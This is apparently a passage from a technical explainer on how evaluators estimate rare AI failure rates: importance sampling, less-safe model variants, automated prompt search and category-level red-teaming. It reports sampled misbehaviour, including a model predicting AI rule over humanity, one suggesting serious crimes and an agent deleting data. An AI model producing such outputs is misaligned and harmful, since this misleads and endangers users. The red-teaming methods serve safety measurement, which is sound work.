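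A different problem arises if the tester draws such prompts very rarely. Suppose the tester samples Welsh prompts at a thousandth of their natural rate and corrects for this by counting each one a thousand times. An audit of 10,000 prompts will then contain 0.05 Welsh prompts on average. About 98% of audits will include no failure in Welsh and will give an estimate of roughly 0.21%. Most of the others will include one, which adds ten percentage points to the estimate. The average over many audits is correct, but nearly every audit gives an estimate that is either half the true rate or about 25 times the true rate.

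A simple safeguard is to draw a tenth of the test prompts at random from the target population. No prompt is then more than ten times rarer in the test than in real use, so no weight exceeds ten. The 1,000 random prompts would include about five in Welsh, with less than a 1% chance of including none.

### Importance sampling

Stratified sampling is a special case of importance sampling. Let q(x) be the share of input x in the target population, as before, and let t(x) be the chance that the tester draws it. Multiplying and dividing by t(x) gives

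prevalence = Σ q(x)·p(x) = Σ t(x)·[q(x)/t(x)]·p(x)

The last sum is an average over the tester's draws, so the tester can estimate it by sampling inputs from t, running each one, and counting a failure on x as w(x) = q(x)/t(x) failures instead of one. The estimate is unbiased if t(x) is above zero for every input that occurs in real use and can cause a failure. With the selection weights s from the opening identity, w(x) equals E[s]/s(x), which cancels the selection exactly.

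*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) applied this to AI agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing. The researchers trained a predictor of how likely the agent was to fail from each starting position. They showed that the estimate varies least if the tester draws each input in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its failure chance. In the example above, a fragile prompt is 2,000 times as likely to fail as a sturdy one, so the tester should oversample it about 45-fold relative to a sturdy one. If the predictor is wrong but never gives a chance of zero, the tester needs more samples for the same precision, but the estimate stays unbiased.

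Uesato and colleagues note that the fastest way to find a failure is to run the most dangerous starting position repeatedly, but that this doesn't show how common failures are. Their own search sampled more widely and was still much faster than random testing. It took a median of 33 episodes instead of 110,000 to find a fall by the simulated body, and five instead of 1,000 to find a car crash.

Agents that fail so rarely provide almost no failures for training a predictor, so the researchers trained it on earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. This works if the finished agent fails in similar ways. If it has a new kind of weakness, the predictor would assign a low failure probability to the inputs that trigger it. Like the Welsh prompts, those inputs would rarely be drawn and would have a huge weight when they were.

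In those simulations, a program generated the starting positions, so the tester could sample from the true distribution. Nobody has such a program for everything people will type into a chatbot. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoided the problem by specifying the input distribution formally. For small language models, they estimated how often the model's first choice for the next token would be a particular, very unlikely one.

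Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal calculations, and both did better than plain sampling. One extrapolation method splits the internal activity for each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so that 1,000 inputs yield a million combinations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that recombining them can bias the estimate, because the two parts are uncorrelated but may not be independent.

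### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

If the tester fixes the prompt, the only randomness left is in the model's choice of words, and the model's own calculations give the exact probability of any response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* takes advantage of this. The researchers made a deliberately less safe version of each model, sampled responses from that version, and gave each harmful response the weight

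w = probability under the original model / probability under the less safe version

Suppose 1,000 responses from the less safe version include 50 harmful ones, each 500 times as likely under that version as under the original model. Each counts as 1/500 of a failure, so the original model's estimated failure rate is 0.1 in 1,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 1,000 responses sampled from the original model would have a 90% chance of containing no harmful responses.

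The researchers tried this on the 313 harmful requests described earlier, using five open models. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. They also measured how often two models flattered users or made things up, using 20 leading questions for each fault. Across these tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and it helped most with the rarest behaviour.

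The comparison on harmful requests leaves out every request for which the 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000. The paper also reports estimates too small for direct sampling to confirm, including five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. For the same request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero, yet one rewording had an estimated 14% chance of a harmful answer. A zero like this may only mean that the sampling missed every harmful response.

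The number of samples can also reverse a safety ranking. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied when they always chose the most likely next word. With a modest number of random samples per request, Llama gave a harmful answer to fewer requests than Qwen. The order reversed after about 1,000 samples, and by 10,000 Llama had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once, compared with 63.9% for Qwen. Llama evidently has more requests with a small but real chance of a harmful answer. Once a tester has estimated that chance, p, for each request, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k can be used to rank the models for any number of attempts, k.

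The method requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. Its estimates also include the judge's mistakes, which can easily outnumber the real failures when harm is this rare.

### When the weights look steady

A response's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the less safe version makes each of 100 tokens 10% less likely than the original does, the response gets a weight of about 38,000. The less safe version will hardly ever write that response, but if it did, that one response would dominate the estimate. The researchers reduced this risk by letting the original model supply some of the words.

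Checking whether the weights vary much can fail to detect the problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the check uses only the responses that happened to appear, and those with the largest weights are the least likely to appear. The check is therefore least reliable when the sampling is worst. In a small example constructed for the paper, most batches contained no responses from a neglected group, and the spread estimated from those batches was far too low.

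Their own method trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, while limiting how much the copy concentrates on a few ways of producing it. They tested it on more than 300 events, such as the appearance of a particular token, in two small models. They chose events whose true probability they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion.

For token events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples from GPT-2, an old and very small model, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is good accuracy for an event that direct sampling might not produce once in 100 million tries. These results are weaker evidence about harmful conduct, because it is much harder to check whether an agent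 has deceived someone than whether a token has appeared.

Yang and colleagues also point out that the earlier method needs examples of the harmful behaviour to build and tune the less safe version. If the behaviour is very rare, those examples are hard to collect, which is the problem the method was meant to solve. They suggest training on a step that must come before the behaviour instead. For example, an agent must issue a delete command to destroy important data, so a copy that issues more of these commands will destroy important data more often, even if most of the commands are harmless. The tester wastes samples if the training signal is too broad, but a signal that is too narrow can make the estimate miss whole routes to the failure.

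### Rare prompts and nested thresholds

RareTrap, a method from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, varies the prompt and needs only the model's replies, so it also works on commercial systems. The tester first declares a prompt distribution. A fixed procedure turns random numbers into 40-token strings, using the vocabulary of a small separate model called the surrogate. The strings needn't make sense, but the tester can draw from exactly the same distribution for every model. The researchers studied two faults that waste computing power: replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that endlessly repeat themselves.

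The tester sends 1,000 of these prompts and keeps the tenth that led to the longest replies. Small random changes to the surviving prompts then produce new ones, and the tester rejects any change that brings the reply below the threshold. A rule for accepting changes keeps the new prompts in the proportions they have in the declared distribution, apart from the restriction to long replies. The tester again keeps the top tenth, and repeats the process until enough replies reach the target. These were the steps for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort:

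| Step | Length reached, in tokens | Share of the prompts at that step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 | 10% |
| 2 | 1,719 | 10% |
| 3 | 8,118 | 10% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 33.5% |

The probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens is the product of the four shares, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The whole run took 3,700 prompts. If the estimate is right, the same number of random prompts would produce about one such reply on average, with a 29% chance of none. RareTrap ends with hundreds of these long replies, which also makes it easier to study what they have in common.

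In four cases, the researchers compared repeated runs with direct sampling, and the average estimates fell within the margin of error. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those checks covered.

The method also needs a measure of how close a reply came to failure. Length works well because a prompt that produces 8,000 tokens is a sensible starting point in the search for one that produces 20,000. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data, where it's clear whether the deletion happened but there may be no natural score for how close the agent came to it.

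RareTrap describes its distributions as "controlled reference measures, not ... estimates of deployment prevalence", and its results support this. Phi-4-reasoning produced at least 20,000 tokens in reply to each of its first 200 prompts, which would make the model unusable if it also happened with ordinary questions. A safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts meant for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Deployment simulation, by contrast, uses real conversations but has too few of them to measure rare events.

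Changing the surrogate changes the prompts, which can change the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models overran on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on 0.93% of those built from another model's. Using the same surrogate for every model makes comparisons fairer, but the size of the gap between two models still depends on the surrogate. With one surrogate, a newer Nemotron model and Qwen3.8-27B repeated themselves about equally often, on 5.7% and 5.0% of prompts. With another, the rates were 0.61% and 0.09%, a sevenfold difference.

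### Prompts that someone might really send

In 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, trained AI agents to write realistic prompts that would bring out a described behaviour in open models such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. An agent learns from its successes, but if the behaviour is rare it may never have one. Transluce therefore guides the search with what it calls the propensity bound. According to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, this is a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet criteria written in ordinary language. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Schwettmann explains that sampling from a separate proposal model gives the agent a smoother signal than waiting for successes.

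Importance weights can provide a lower bound of this kind. Let P be the chance that the original model shows the behaviour in response to a given prompt. If the proposal model writes only responses that show it, then

log P ≥ average of log w

because the average of several logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average. Suppose the proposal model writes two harmful responses equally often, and the original model gives them probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. The true chance of either is just over one in 10,000, but the bound is only two in a million. A high bound is therefore a reliable warning about a prompt, while a low one is no reassurance.

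The bound also doesn't measure how often anyone will write the prompt. Schwettmann says that Transluce's search techniques don't show how likely the situations they find are in the real world, and suggests measuring behaviour on real user data or building realistic simulations of users.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), which Transluce published in July, catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour in six open models. In one harmless pattern, DeepSeek-V4-Flash responds in Russian to an English question about ethics. After finding prompts that worked, the researchers sampled many new responses to measure how often each behaviour occurred. The rates ranged from 1% to nearly 100%. These are elicitation probabilities for prompts found by searching, and they don't give the prevalence of the behaviours because nobody knows how common those prompts are.

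Chowdhury and colleagues found that automated searches often exploited gaps in the judge's instructions. Their first judge for self-harm, for example, counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. They had people review what the searches found and revised the instructions until the judge's labels consistently matched the reviewers' labels.

### Categories instead of single prompts

A prompt of more than a few words will probably never recur word for word, and a small rewording can change the chance of failure by orders of magnitude. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore search for categories of query that bring out bad behaviour. A category is a short description, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

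The method uses two models trained with 1.4 million queries from public datasets. One writes categories, and the other writes 16 queries that fit each category. The model under test answers these queries, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer violates a given principle, such as not being sexist. The category's score is the average of these ratings, and the search looks for categories with high scores. It can also exclude queries that openly ask for bad behaviour.

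Some of the results would be hard to guess. Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about its childhood in China when asked for an essay about the Spring Festival. Llama 3.1 8B often predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a timeline of the distant future. Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested serious crimes when asked for a short list of business ideas in the "grey market" for cars, which is unofficial but legal.

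With 102,400 queries per search, both of the team's search methods found higher-scoring categories than random sampling did in every setting. For Llama and the principle against AI supremacy, the two methods' best categories scored 11.7 and 10.9, while the best from random sampling scored 2.9. At 16 queries per category, the budget covers at most 6,400 categories, and the best of that many will score high partly by luck. But the random sampling score is also for its best category, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap.

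These scores aren't probabilities. They have no natural unit, and Rahn and colleagues used a different scoring model for each principle, so scores for racism and illegal activity aren't comparable. Counting violations would give a rate within the category, but 16 queries are too few to estimate it precisely. If 8 of the 16 answers were violations, the true rate could be from about 25% to 75%.

A claim about deployment would also need the category's share of traffic:

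violations from a category = its share of queries × violation rate within it

Rahn and colleagues point out that a common category with a low violation rate can matter as much as a rare one with a high rate. A category that makes up one query in 50,000, with a violation rate of 50%, causes 10 violations per million queries. A category that makes up one query in 100, with a violation rate of 1%, causes 100. A search for the highest average score will find the rare category and miss the common one.

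A developer could estimate the missing share by checking what fraction of a random sample of real conversations fits the description. Adding up the violations from several categories that don't overlap would then give a lower bound on prevalence, apart from sampling error, because the search may have missed other bad categories. This bound is much more useful than one for a single prompt, but it still assumes that real queries in the category resemble those the generator writes.

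### Whose distribution

All these estimates depend on a chosen input distribution, and they can change greatly if the choice is wrong. In the stratified audit, suppose flagged prompts rise from 5.85% of traffic to 20%. The tester can recalculate the failure rate as 0.64% without running any new prompts, assuming that about 15% of flagged prompts are still fragile. But if users have learned which prompts cause failures and the flagged group now contains only fragile ones, the true rate is 4.0%.

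A very small probability does give some protection against changes in traffic. If no input becomes more than k times as common, the failure rate can't rise more than k-fold. With k = 1,000, a failure rate of one in a billion would rise to at most one in a million. Wu and Hilton give a related reason for estimating such small probabilities: a change in the inputs can make the worst behaviour much more likely.

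No useful limit on k applies to attackers. If a declared distribution draws 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, each string has a probability of about 1 in 10^94. An attacker who finds one harmful string and sends it every time makes it about 10^94 times as common. The attacker also chooses the string by watching how this particular model responds, so a tester can't write down the attacker's distribution in advance.
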